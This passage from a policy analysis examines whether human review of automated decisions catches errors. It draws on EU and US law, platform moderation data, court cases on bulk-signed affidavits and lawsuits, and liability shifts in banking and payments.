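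Assigning reviewers to complaints appears to be a good way to catch mistakes. By Facebook's own measure, about 4% of its automated actions are wrong, while platforms reverse 30% or more of the decisions that users challenge. A reviewer who handles complaints may see around ten times as many mistakes per case as one who examines random removals. The workload is also manageable, since 45.3 million complaints at one minute each would occupy about 900 full-time staff. The comparison of error rates is rough because the complaint total includes online shops and precision has no standard definition.

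The reversal rate doesn't show how many mistakes these reviewers catch. YouTube may reverse fewer decisions because it makes fewer errors, its users complain more readily, or its reviewers are reluctant to overrule the software. The platforms also restrict people who complain too much. Maynard counts 1.5 million suspensions at YouTube for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in the same six months.

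Article 20(6) sets no minimum review time or catch rate. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a written question in the European Parliament, asked the Commission how it enforces the ban on purely automated decisions. Enforcement is difficult because an employee's recorded approval, like a doctor's signature on an insurance denial, is weak evidence of a careful review.

Better information for reviewers may help more than a stricter rule. Meta has promised to let users who challenge a removal or demotion write an explanation and attach up to three supporting files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). A reviewer could then learn, for example, that a violent video was part of a news report. People who report illegal content will reach the form in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, which could bring more wrongly kept posts to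 a reviewer's attention. The European Commission made the promises legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

### What outside dispute bodies find

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to a certified outside body. The platform pays for the procedure but does not have to follow the decision. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) gives results from one of these bodies, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms.

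| Decisions by Appeals Centre Europe | Number | Share against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Removed content, reviewed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up, reviewed | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended accounts, reviewed | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All reviewed decisions | 2,907 | 59% |
| Reviewed and default decisions together | 10,285 | 88% |

In default decisions, which made up 72% of the total, the Centre ruled for the user without seeing the content because the platform did not provide it. Including them raises the platforms' apparent failure rate from 59% to 88%. Neither figure is an error rate, because people mostly challenge decisions they think are wrong, as with insurance appeals, and because the platform influences which cases receive a proper review. It could withhold content when it expects to lose, or it may be unable to find an old post.

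Default decisions also help explain some striking figures from elsewhere. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights, a German dispute body where two of them work, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings in 2025. But in disputes where the platform should have supplied the restricted content, User Rights made 66% of its decisions without the information it needed, and nearly all of these favoured the user.

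The overturn rate can also change because different people complain. From October 2025 to September 2026, the Centre overturned 74% of the decisions it could review, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). That does not necessarily mean moderation became worse. Disputes rose to 43,000, from about 24,000 in the earlier report, and campaign groups can submit many complaints about one kind of post. In the earlier period, hate speech that platforms had left up accounted for about half of all reviewed decisions.

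The DSA has given users a route to independent reviewers, but these outside bodies receive too few disputes to correct many mistakes directly. By Maynard's count, they received about 15,000 in the second half of 2025, or one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves. The reviewers also often lack the power to restore a post, and platforms differ in how often they comply. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok ultimately handled content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta. Often the reviewers don't even have the post. Google supplied only two of the more than 850 items that Appeals Centre Europe requested over a year.

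### Cross-check and the importance of the account

Meta's cross-check programme shows how a platform allocates human review when the law leaves the choice mostly to the company. The Wall Street Journal described the programme in 2021, using documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen. Meta then asked the Oversight Board, which it had created to review its moderation decisions, to assess the programme. The board published its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* in December 2022.

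At the time, Meta was trying to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day. Even at 99% accuracy, it would have made a million mistakes a day. Cross-check was meant to prevent the most damaging wrongful removals by delaying action until a person had looked at the post again. It had two queues, one for posts from accounts on Meta's lists and one for posts that software had ranked.

| | Posts from listed accounts | Posts ranked by software |
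|---|---|---|
| Main reason for review | Who posted it | Likelihood of error, severity of the penalty, topic, expected reach and account |
| Human review guaranteed? | Yes | No |
| Share that reviewers found acceptable | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 80%, later about 70% |
| If no reviewer is available | Stays up until someone reviews it | Meta applies the original decision after two to four days |

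Reviewers had to deal with the listed accounts before the ranked posts. When they did reach the ranked posts, they usually found that the original decision was wrong. The Oversight Board concluded that Meta was probably enforcing many wrongful decisions against posts that dropped out of this queue unread. If those posts resembled the ones that reviewers saw, moving reviewers from the list, where the overturn rate had fallen to 30%, to the queue, where it was 70%, would have corrected more than twice as many decisions.

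Overturn rates are an imperfect guide to where the mistakes were. Posts from listed accounts could reach specialists who could apply exceptions, such as for newsworthy content, that ordinary moderators could not. Some of these specialists' reversals may therefore reflect the exceptions rather than errors in the first decision. Meta gave the Board no information showing that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

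The extra review also delayed the removal of harmful posts. A post from a listed account could go through five reviews and stayed visible throughout. Decisions took more than five days on average, and one took 222 days. The Wall Street Journal reported that the footballer Neymar had posted intimate images of another person without consent. According to The Guardian, the video stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed a backlog of reviews.

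Legal risk was one reason for putting an account on the lists, for example if a mistake could affect a lawsuit against Meta. Commercial value and reputation mattered more. Meta considered how much an account spent on advertising and how senior an executive would have to step in if something went wrong. It told the Oversight Board that it preferred to leave up too much content from these accounts because of "the perception of censorship". The lists also covered governments, news organisations and accounts that Meta had wrongly penalised before, but the Board found that the programme seemed designed more for business concerns than for the human rights commitments that Meta cited.

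This fits the model of review after a complaint. A wrongful removal does the platform more harm if the account belongs to a celebrity or advertiser than if it belongs to almost anyone else. Removing legal liability, as Section 230 largely did, was therefore not enough to direct reviewers to the most likely mistakes. Public criticism may have done more. The Oversight Board understood that Meta had introduced the ranked queue for all users partly in response to such criticism. According to Meta, it still gives some accounts special treatment, though it renamed the list-based programme Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024.

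### Child-abuse reports and the question of who opened the file

US federal law requires platforms that know of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. The law does not require platforms to search for the material, but many do. Since 2024, a large platform that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. The law also protects platforms from most lawsuits over the reports they send, so they have the same reason as banks to report doubtful cases.

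Whether an employee looked at the file can affect the criminal case. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the police to get a warrant for a search, but it doesn't restrict private companies acting on their own. Under the private-search rule, the police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, but they need one to go further.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software flagged four images attached to Luke Wilson's emails because their hashes, or digital fingerprints, matched those of images Google employees had classified as child sexual abuse. Nobody at Google opened the attachments before reporting them, and NCMEC forwarded them unopened. A police officer then viewed them without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the officer had gone beyond the private search by learning more than Google's software had revealed.

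Courts disagree about this. Federal appeals courts in two other regions have allowed officers to open files without a warrant after a hash match. The one in New York agreed with *Wilson* on the private-search rule but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. Where the *Wilson* rule applies, a platform employee who opens a file before reporting it can spare the police from needing a warrant. Unlike shield value, this benefit goes to the police, while the platform pays for the review and its employee has to see the image.

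The rule also does not direct employees to the files where they would catch the most errors. An exact hash match means the file is identical to one a person has already assessed, so a second look will rarely change the result unless the first assessment was wrong. Mistakes are more likely when AI flags a new image as abuse, because nobody has assessed it before. *Wilson* gives the police equal reason to want a person to view the file in both situations.

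Having a human reviewer look at a new image may not be enough to catch a mistake either. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor. Google Flagged Him as a Criminal* (Kashmir Hill, The New York Times, 2022) describes a father who photographed his son's swollen genitals for a medical consultation. Google's AI flagged the photographs, and a human reviewer confirmed the decision. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the father's account. The company said its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness. Knowing that a doctor had requested the photographs would have corrected the mistake, but the images did not show that.

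Poor reports also take up investigators' time. NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people, including staff at platforms, NCMEC and law-enforcement agencies. It found that officers struggled to tell which reports were urgent, partly because many lacked important information. If a platform did not indicate that someone had viewed a file, NCMEC and the police might be unable to open it without a warrant.

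More recent evidence points to problems with automated reports in particular. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon. Amazon had scanned data it collected for training AI and set its system to flag files broadly, accepting many false positives. It did not say enough about where the files came from for investigators to act on the reports. In February, The Guardian reported testimony from an investigator in New Mexico's case against Meta, who described many of the company's tips as "junk". Investigators there blamed Meta's use of AI, but the testimony does not show what share of the tips was useless.

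Germany's federal police receive NCMEC reports about suspects in Germany, and they found that about 106,000 of the 206,000 they received in 2024 were relevant under German criminal law. The figure does not separate automated reports from those that an employee had checked, and some of the reports found not relevant may have concerned conduct that is illegal only in the United States.

If platform staff opened more files before reporting them, they could remove some false alarms and help the police act sooner on the rest. But Congress can't easily order platforms to search and review users' files, because courts might then treat the platforms as government agents and exclude evidence they found without a warrant.

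## Do current laws require a reviewer, or review that works?

Under the *Wilson* ruling on child-abuse images, it matters whether a platform employee opened the file, but not how well the employee judged it. Many laws on human review likewise set no standard for how well the reviewer judges. Some require only that a person take part, while others also require that person to have training, information or the power to disagree. None of the rules in the table below requires anyone to measure what share of errors reviewers catch, and neither do the state laws on insurance denials or the Digital Services Act's rule on complaints.

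| Rule | What it requires | What a company can show |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can oversee effectively | Design documents, instructions and working override controls |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Competent, trained reviewers with authority and support | Staffing and training records, system logs |
| EU data-protection law | Real human involvement in important decisions, or else a legal ground for automating them | That someone with power to change the decision considered the case |
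| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from a defective product | That the product was not defective or did not cause the harm |
| English negligence law | Reasonable care | That it followed a defensible professional practice |
| US exemption for medical software | Advice whose basis a clinician can review independently | Labels and explanations written for the clinician |

### Oversight duties in the AI Act

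The AI Act's oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that score credit applicants, rank job candidates or form part of certain medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's official text, *Article 14*, lists what those people must be able to do: understand the system's limits and watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A provider can cite its instructions, warnings and override button as evidence of compliance without testing how many errors a reviewer finds.

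The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They can organise their own staff as they choose, and the Act sets no minimum review time per case. Regulators can fine a large company that breaks these duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, even if the system has harmed nobody.

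Article 15 of the Act does require the provider to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. A bank may therefore know that a system is right 95% of the time without knowing whether its staff catch half of the remaining errors or none.

The Act's strictest rule on reviewers covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, the pair will catch 84%. If the same lookalikes fool both of them, the second reviewer adds nothing. The Act requires the system to log who verified each match, but not how often those reviewers are right. EU or national law can waive the second reviewer in policing and border control, where a false match can do the most harm.

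The AI Act names only one psychological bias, automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first EU law to name any, but they doubt that the provision will achieve much. The provider has to enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, yet the bias arises at the deployer, where workload and motivation also affect it. A regulator would also struggle to prove a breach, because showing that a reviewer trusted the machine too much requires knowing the right answer, which is difficult or impossible to establish for many decisions.

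Results from Qazi and colleagues' trained physicians and Kupfer and colleagues' forewarned recruiters suggest that awareness of automation bias may not be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to refer to the latest research on this bias. Providers who follow those standards are presumed to comply with the Act. Most of the standards were still in preparation in May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

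The oversight duties do not apply yet, partly because of delays in preparing standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that bought a scoring system in early 2027 could therefore use it for years without the Act requiring a competent reviewer.

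The same regulation weakened a duty already in force. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Can a reviewer take a system out of the rules?

High-risk status is expensive, so a provider might try to avoid it by adding a human reviewer. That wouldn't work under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. The draft classifies a system by what it is for, whether or not a person is involved.

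Under the draft, the presence of a reviewer does not make a high-risk system low-risk, even if the reviewer has full power to overturn every output. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads the draft more narrowly, as a rule about reviewers who cannot in fact overturn an output, but the draft contains no such condition.

Human involvement can still help a provider show that the system does only a minor task. For instance, software that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions may count as preparatory, but software that recommends a decision on the claim does not. Another exemption covers tools that compare completed human decisions with past patterns. Before such a tool's result changes a decision, a person must carry out a "proper" review, which the Commission interprets as meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer must consider the elements of the original assessment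 as well as the tool's result.

This description of review is demanding, but it applies only to that exemption, and the guidelines would not be binding even in final form. The European Commission plans separate guidance on complying with the oversight duties themselves, and could use it to ask deployers to test their reviewers.

Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that a regulator can see from staffing and training records that a company assigned and trained a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer can still catch errors. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee-ligament tears from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

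### SCHUFA and the "solely automated" decision

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

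A company can therefore involve a person before the decision and avoid the rule, or automate the decision and provide a person on request. Guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the person's involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The company should also record how far people are involved, but the guidelines don't require it to record how many errors they correct.

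A case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, tested whether a person at the end of the process is enough. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. The agency described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that lenders made the decisions.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges were concerned that applicants would otherwise have no protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not be required to explain it.

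The court thus considered both who acted last and how much the score influenced the outcome. Under this approach, having a nominal reviewer protects a lender less. But the score's influence, like an override rate, is a poor measure of how well review works, and a lender could reduce it by telling its officers to override the score more often.

National courts have examined reviewers more directly. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had taken part in the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

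### What the Product Liability Directive changes

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for countries to write it into national law. It expressly covers software, and a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. A claimant who relies on the presumption for technically complex cases must still show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

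Human review gives the manufacturer little protection here. If defective software misses a tumour and a careless radiologist misses it too, the patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer. The manufacturer may then try to recover part of the money from the hospital or radiologist, but the patient does not have to wait for the outcome.

A reviewer could still affect whether the software counts as defective. A manufacturer might argue that its product is safe because the instructions require a radiologist to check every result. But the court must also consider foreseeable uses of the product, which include some radiologists accepting almost every result. Evidence that reviewers catch few errors could then help the patient, although nobody has to collect it. Once Article 14 applies, a breach of it could also help, because courts presume a defect when a product violates safety requirements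 meant to prevent that kind of harm.

The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss. It does not cover a loan or job lost because of a wrong score, and it generally does not make the hospital or bank that organised the review liable.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled some of that gap. In negligence cases, it would have let courts presume that certain breaches had caused the AI's harmful output. One of those breaches was failing to design a high-risk system for effective human oversight. The Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer reports that no successor is planned. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's own law.

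### How English negligence law treats review

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published a statement on liability for harm from AI under the law of England and Wales. The statement is not binding, but courts have relied on the group's earlier statement about cryptoassets. The taskforce says that AI is not a legal person and cannot be liable, so ordinary negligence law applies to the people and companies that develop and use it.

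That law does not require a particular kind of reviewer. Professionals can usually defend themselves by showing that a responsible body of their peers would have done the same, provided the practice withstands logical analysis. A court could find that signing AI outputs without reading them fails this test, even if the whole profession does it.

A low catch rate can also protect the defendant, because the claimant has to show that careful review would probably have prevented the harm. Suppose even a careful reviewer would have caught only 40% of such errors. The error would then probably have got through anyway, so a claimant who proves that the reviewer didn't look would normally still lose on causation. An organisation could therefore benefit from giving its reviewer a task that even a careful person would usually fail. The claimant's better argument would be that the organisation should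 have tested the system or checked it at another stage, as Sampson's widow tried to argue too late in the HeartWise case.

### The FDA's test of independent review

Medical software qualifies for the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act only if it advises a health professional and does not analyse medical images or signals, which excludes the radiology products. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

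The FDA's guidance on this test, revised in January 2026, says developers should explain in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in validation. It also notes that a clinician who must act urgently may have no time to review anything. But developers do not have to show that clinicians read the explanation, or that those who read it catch more errors.

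The revision also relaxed a safeguard in the 2022 guidance, which generally required software to offer a list of options, partly because the FDA worried that clinicians would simply accept a single answer. The agency now says it will not enforce the rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Europe's draft guidelines take nearly the opposite approach, since a specific recommendation on a case cannot count as preparatory.

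### Could a weak oversight rule be worse than none?

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies therefore give flawed systems undeserved legitimacy. An agency can answer criticism of an inaccurate algorithm by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision, and can blame that employee when something goes wrong. The economist Johannes Walter similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

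Whether such a policy does harm depends on what the agency would otherwise have done. If it would have rejected the algorithm, the promise of review has led it to adopt a flawed system. If it would have used the algorithm anyway, even a reviewer who catches 10% of the errors may be better than no reviewer, as long as false overrides don't outweigh the benefit. Green's survey of policies cannot show which situation is more common.

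He proposes making agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. They would need evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review and reject the plan. This comes closer to requiring a measured catch rate than any of the laws above. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that effective oversight requires, among other things, a way to evaluate it.

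Defenders of the AI Act can reply that a duty to assign competent people with authority is a start. The commentary that Duke Health summarises lists four conditions for useful review: knowledge, authority, time and the practical ability to intervene. Articles 14 and 26 cover all but time, and they cover that too if regulators treat it as part of the "necessary support". The duty also falls on the organisation, so a reviewer who was never trained can point to it if their employer blames them. A regulator can also act on missing training before anyone is harmed.

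This reply is persuasive about the worst cases, such as an employee who has no power to reject an output. It is weaker where competent people with full authority still miss errors, as the physicians and programmers in the experiments did. Only testing how well they catch errors would reveal that problem.

### When courts looked behind the signature

American courts have faced a similar question about sworn statements and lawyers' signatures, in cases where organisations had to defend people who approved documents in bulk. These cases did not involve modern AI.

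In about half the states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home. An employee usually swears in an affidavit, based on personal knowledge of the records, that the borrower has defaulted and owes a certain amount. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one for every minute of the working day. He did not read the affidavits in full or sign them in front of a notary.

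In one of Stephan's cases, *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury*, a Maine judge set aside the ruling for the lender and made it pay some of the borrower's legal costs. Stephan's affidavit was worthless as evidence because he did not know whether what he had sworn was true, so the borrower did not have to prove that the figures were wrong. The state's highest court called the practice "reprehensible" in 2011 but declined to order a harsher penalty.

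Debt-collection lawyers face a related test. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act prohibits collectors from falsely implying that a demand comes from a lawyer. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a federal appeals court applied the ban to a lawyer whose printed signature appeared on about a million letters a year. Courts have since required "meaningful involvement", meaning the lawyer must have formed a professional judgment about the debt.

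The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used this test against Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm. According to the CFPB, the firm filed more than 350,000 debt-collection suits in the state between 2009 and 2013, relying on software and non-lawyers to prepare them. One lawyer signed about 138,000 in two years, roughly 1,300 a week, and the CFPB alleged that the firm expected its lawyers to spend less than a minute on each.

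In July 2015 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, rejecting the firm's argument that the CFPB was regulating the practice of law. The firm settled that December without a trial, paying a $3.1 million penalty and agreeing not to sue unless it had reviewed specific documents about the account. The penalty came to about $9 per Georgia suit, enough for five minutes of a lawyer's time at $100 an hour.

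In *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler* (2014), records showed that a New Jersey lawyer spent four seconds on the complaint against Daniel Bock. He reviewed 673 complaints that day and approved 663. The judge ruled that this was not meaningful involvement. But an appeals court later sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether Bock had suffered the kind of harm that allowed him to sue.

Courts can also credit work done earlier in the process. In 2018 the CFPB lost a case against the Ohio firm Weltman, Weinberg & Reis over its demand letters. The firm's lawyers did not study each account before a letter went out, but they had helped design and supervise the process, and the judge found that they were meaningfully involved. Such a rule allows a firm to move its lawyers from the final signature to the point where they can find faulty data, provided the court examines what they do there.

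### Did practice change?

The foreclosure cases led to the more demanding reform. GMAC and several large banks suspended foreclosures in late 2010 while they reviewed their paperwork. In 2012 the five largest mortgage companies reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement required the people who signed affidavits to review the evidence and banned bonuses that rewarded haste.

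The settlement also required the companies to test samples of their work, and an independent monitor checked the results. For most measures, including the accuracy of affidavits, a company failed if more than 5% of the sampled cases contained errors. For wrongful foreclosure sales, the limit was 1%. In 2013 the monitor reported that several companies had failed some of the tests, and they had to submit plans to correct the problems. The tests measured the errors that remained after review, rather than the share that reviewers caught, but a company could not pass just by showing that documents had been signed. The requirement lasted only three and a half years.

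Debt collection seems to have changed less. The CFPB sued the New York firm Forster & Garbus in 2019, alleging that its lawyers had not been meaningfully involved in more than 99,000 suits filed from 2014 to 2016. Some of that period came after the Hanna settlement. In 2015 the agency also ordered the two largest buyers of consumer debt, Encore Capital and Portfolio Recovery Associates, to stop suing without proper documents. It took action against both again, in 2020 and 2023, for breaking those orders.

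These repeated cases show that the practice survived, but not how common it remained. Nobody has published the share of wrongful suits before and after the Hanna case, and court results don't reveal it because so many suits go uncontested. The Pew Charitable Trusts found in 2020 that more than 70% of debt suits in the places it studied ended in a default judgment, usually because the person sued never responded. In those cases, the lawyer who signed the complaint may have been the last person with a reason to check whether the debt was real.

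## Has shifting liability ever moved checks to where they work?

American regulators repeatedly penalised law firms and debt buyers for filing unchecked lawsuits, but nobody knows whether the share of wrongful suits fell. There are better records from banking and medicine of what happens when a different party has to pay for errors, or when errors become too expensive to ignore. Most of these changes predate modern AI, and most of the resulting checks are done by machines rather than people. These cases can still show whether the party that pays for errors starts checking where it can catch them.

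### Disputed cash-machine withdrawals

In the 1980s and early 1990s, bank customers in the United States and Britain sometimes denied making cash withdrawals that appeared on their statements. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson compared how the two countries handled these disputes.

American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer was committing fraud. When Dorothy Judd disputed several withdrawals, Citibank argued that she must have made them because its system could not be wrong. The judge rejected this argument because it placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her, according to Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security*.

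When customers disputed withdrawals, British banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. One bank had a police constable, John Munden, prosecuted for attempted deception after he complained about six withdrawals totalling £460. At his trial it emerged that the bank had not properly investigated his case or another 150 to 200 disputed transactions. The court still convicted him, and he cleared his name only on appeal in 1996.

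British customers therefore bore losses from a system they could not inspect, while the banks that ran it had little reason to look for faults. The banks also could not see patterns of fraud, because branch staff sent complainants away and nobody kept a central record. In 1992 a government minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals made each day. During a lawsuit by hundreds of customers, the official figure rose in steps to 1 in 34,000, about 44 times as high. Anderson guessed that the rate was 1 in 10,000.

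American and British banks also bought different protection. In places where fraud was common, such as New York and Los Angeles, American banks installed cameras at cash machines to settle disputes. British banks bought hardware security modules, locked-down computers that keep customers' PINs secret even from the bank's own programmers. Most American banks did without the modules, even though American banks were the ones paying for fraud. Anderson concluded that the modules' real purpose was to show due diligence. Banks in either country could use them to prevent fraud, but only British banks could also point to them when a customer complained. This shield value led British banks to buy the more impressive check instead of the more useful one.

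Anderson writes in *Why Information Security is Hard* that American banks suffered much less fraud than British banks while spending less on security. He does not give matched fraud rates for the two countries, and he had advised the customers suing the British banks, so this is an informed expert's judgement rather than a measurement. He does report that false claims under the American rule cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year, although British bankers predicted an avalanche of them if they paid whenever a customer complained.

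### Shops without chip readers

Until 2015, the bank that issued a payment card usually bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit copy in an American shop. From 1 October that year, the card networks made the shop pay if the card had a chip and the shop had no chip reader. If both the issuer and the shop had adopted chips, or neither had, the issuer still paid. A chip produces a new code for each transaction, which makes it very hard to copy, unlike a magnetic stripe.

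The liability shift clearly moved the check. Chips authenticated less than 5% of in-person debit and credit card payments by value in 2015 and nearly 90% in 2022, according to a February 2025 Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City briefing by the economist Fumiko Hayashi.

Its effect on fraud is less clear. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) reports that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The total rose slightly, which is consistent with criminals moving online.

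But online shopping was also growing quickly, so total remote fraud could rise even if the rate per dollar spent did not. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, calculated that rate for ordinary debit cards on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks. It rose from $14.30 per $10,000 of remote spending in 2013 to $16.90 in 2015, before the shift could have had much effect, and then by about $2 every two years through 2019. Other countries had seen a surge after introducing chips, but the United States did not. Criminals may have had little need to move online because fraud in American shops was still easy after the shift.

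The figures for in-person debit payments support that explanation:

| Fraud per $10,000 of in-person debit spending | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, networks that traditionally use PINs | $3.20 | $1.70 |
| Counterfeit cards, Visa, Mastercard and Discover | $9.00 | $9.10 |
| Lost or stolen cards, networks that traditionally use PINs | $1.10 | about $1.60 |
| Lost or stolen cards, Visa, Mastercard and Discover | $1.60 | $4.50 |

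On the larger networks, counterfeit fraud fell to $6.60 by 2017, then returned to its old level. According to the Kansas City Fed briefing, part of the increase may have come from criminals who put deliberately damaged chips on counterfeit cards so that terminals would read the magnetic stripe instead. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud was down to about $0.10 per $10,000.

Shops could buy chip readers, but issuers and networks decided whether cards kept the magnetic stripe and whether customers had to enter a PIN. A chip shows that a card is genuine but doesn't show that the person holding it is its owner, and in 2018 the larger networks dropped the signature requirement too. By 2021, shops bore $7.90 of in-person losses per $10,000 on these networks, while issuers bore $4.30. The liability rule had therefore led shops to adopt the one check they controlled, but it left gaps they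 could do little about.

### Britain makes both banks pay for a scam

In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example by posing as their bank or selling goods that don't exist. The victim approves the payment, so banks long treated the loss as the victim's own. Many large British banks later signed a voluntary code, and in 2023 its members refunded 68% of what their customers lost, compared with 17% at firms outside the code. The bank that received the money generally paid nothing.

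Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Firms can refuse customers who were not careful enough, unless those customers were vulnerable, and can deduct up to £100 from a refund. The rule does not cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

Each half of the bill goes to a firm that can act against the scam. The sending firm can question a payment before it leaves, and the receiving firm can look for "mule" accounts, which criminals use to collect stolen money. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, found that firms had strengthened both kinds of check. They added software to score payments and accounts for risk, held back suspicious payments and made their warnings more specific. For the riskiest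 payments, specialist staff spoke to customers directly to persuade them they were being deceived.

This is targeted human review, and the firms whose liability had grown most invested the most in it. Firms outside the old code more often described large new programmes, while members of the code mainly improved existing controls for outgoing payments. One firm outside the code said the rule had led its chief executive to review its defences, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses were about half what it had forecast. The PSR had also begun publishing each large bank's fraud record in 2023, but Frontier Economics found little evidence that this changed what firms did, so liability appears to have mattered more than publicity.

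Scam losses on Britain's main instant-payment system were about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms with the worst record of receiving scam payments cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the best record cut theirs by at most 23%. Firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway, but chance is unlikely to explain why the worst firms had received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their size, as the best.

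The PSR attributes the whole fall to its policy. Frontier Economics is more cautious, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. The evaluation also covers only scams that victims reported within six months, which leaves out many investment scams. Some criminals probably also switched to payments abroad, which the rule does not cover. Losses on those payments rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025.

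Prevention and administration cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, so the basic net benefit is £17 million to £29 million. If scams that take longer to surface fell in proportion, and if the rule caused all the increase abroad, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. These figures leave out the distress victims avoided and any growth in scams that would have occurred without the rule.

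The prospect of a refund does not seem to have made customers careless. Only 24% knew about the policy in January 2025. According to the PSR (2026), firms had refunded 88% of the money lost in eligible claims by March 2026 and rejected 3% of claims for lack of care. But firms told the evaluators that carelessness is hard to prove, so the low rejection rate is weak evidence that customers are careful.

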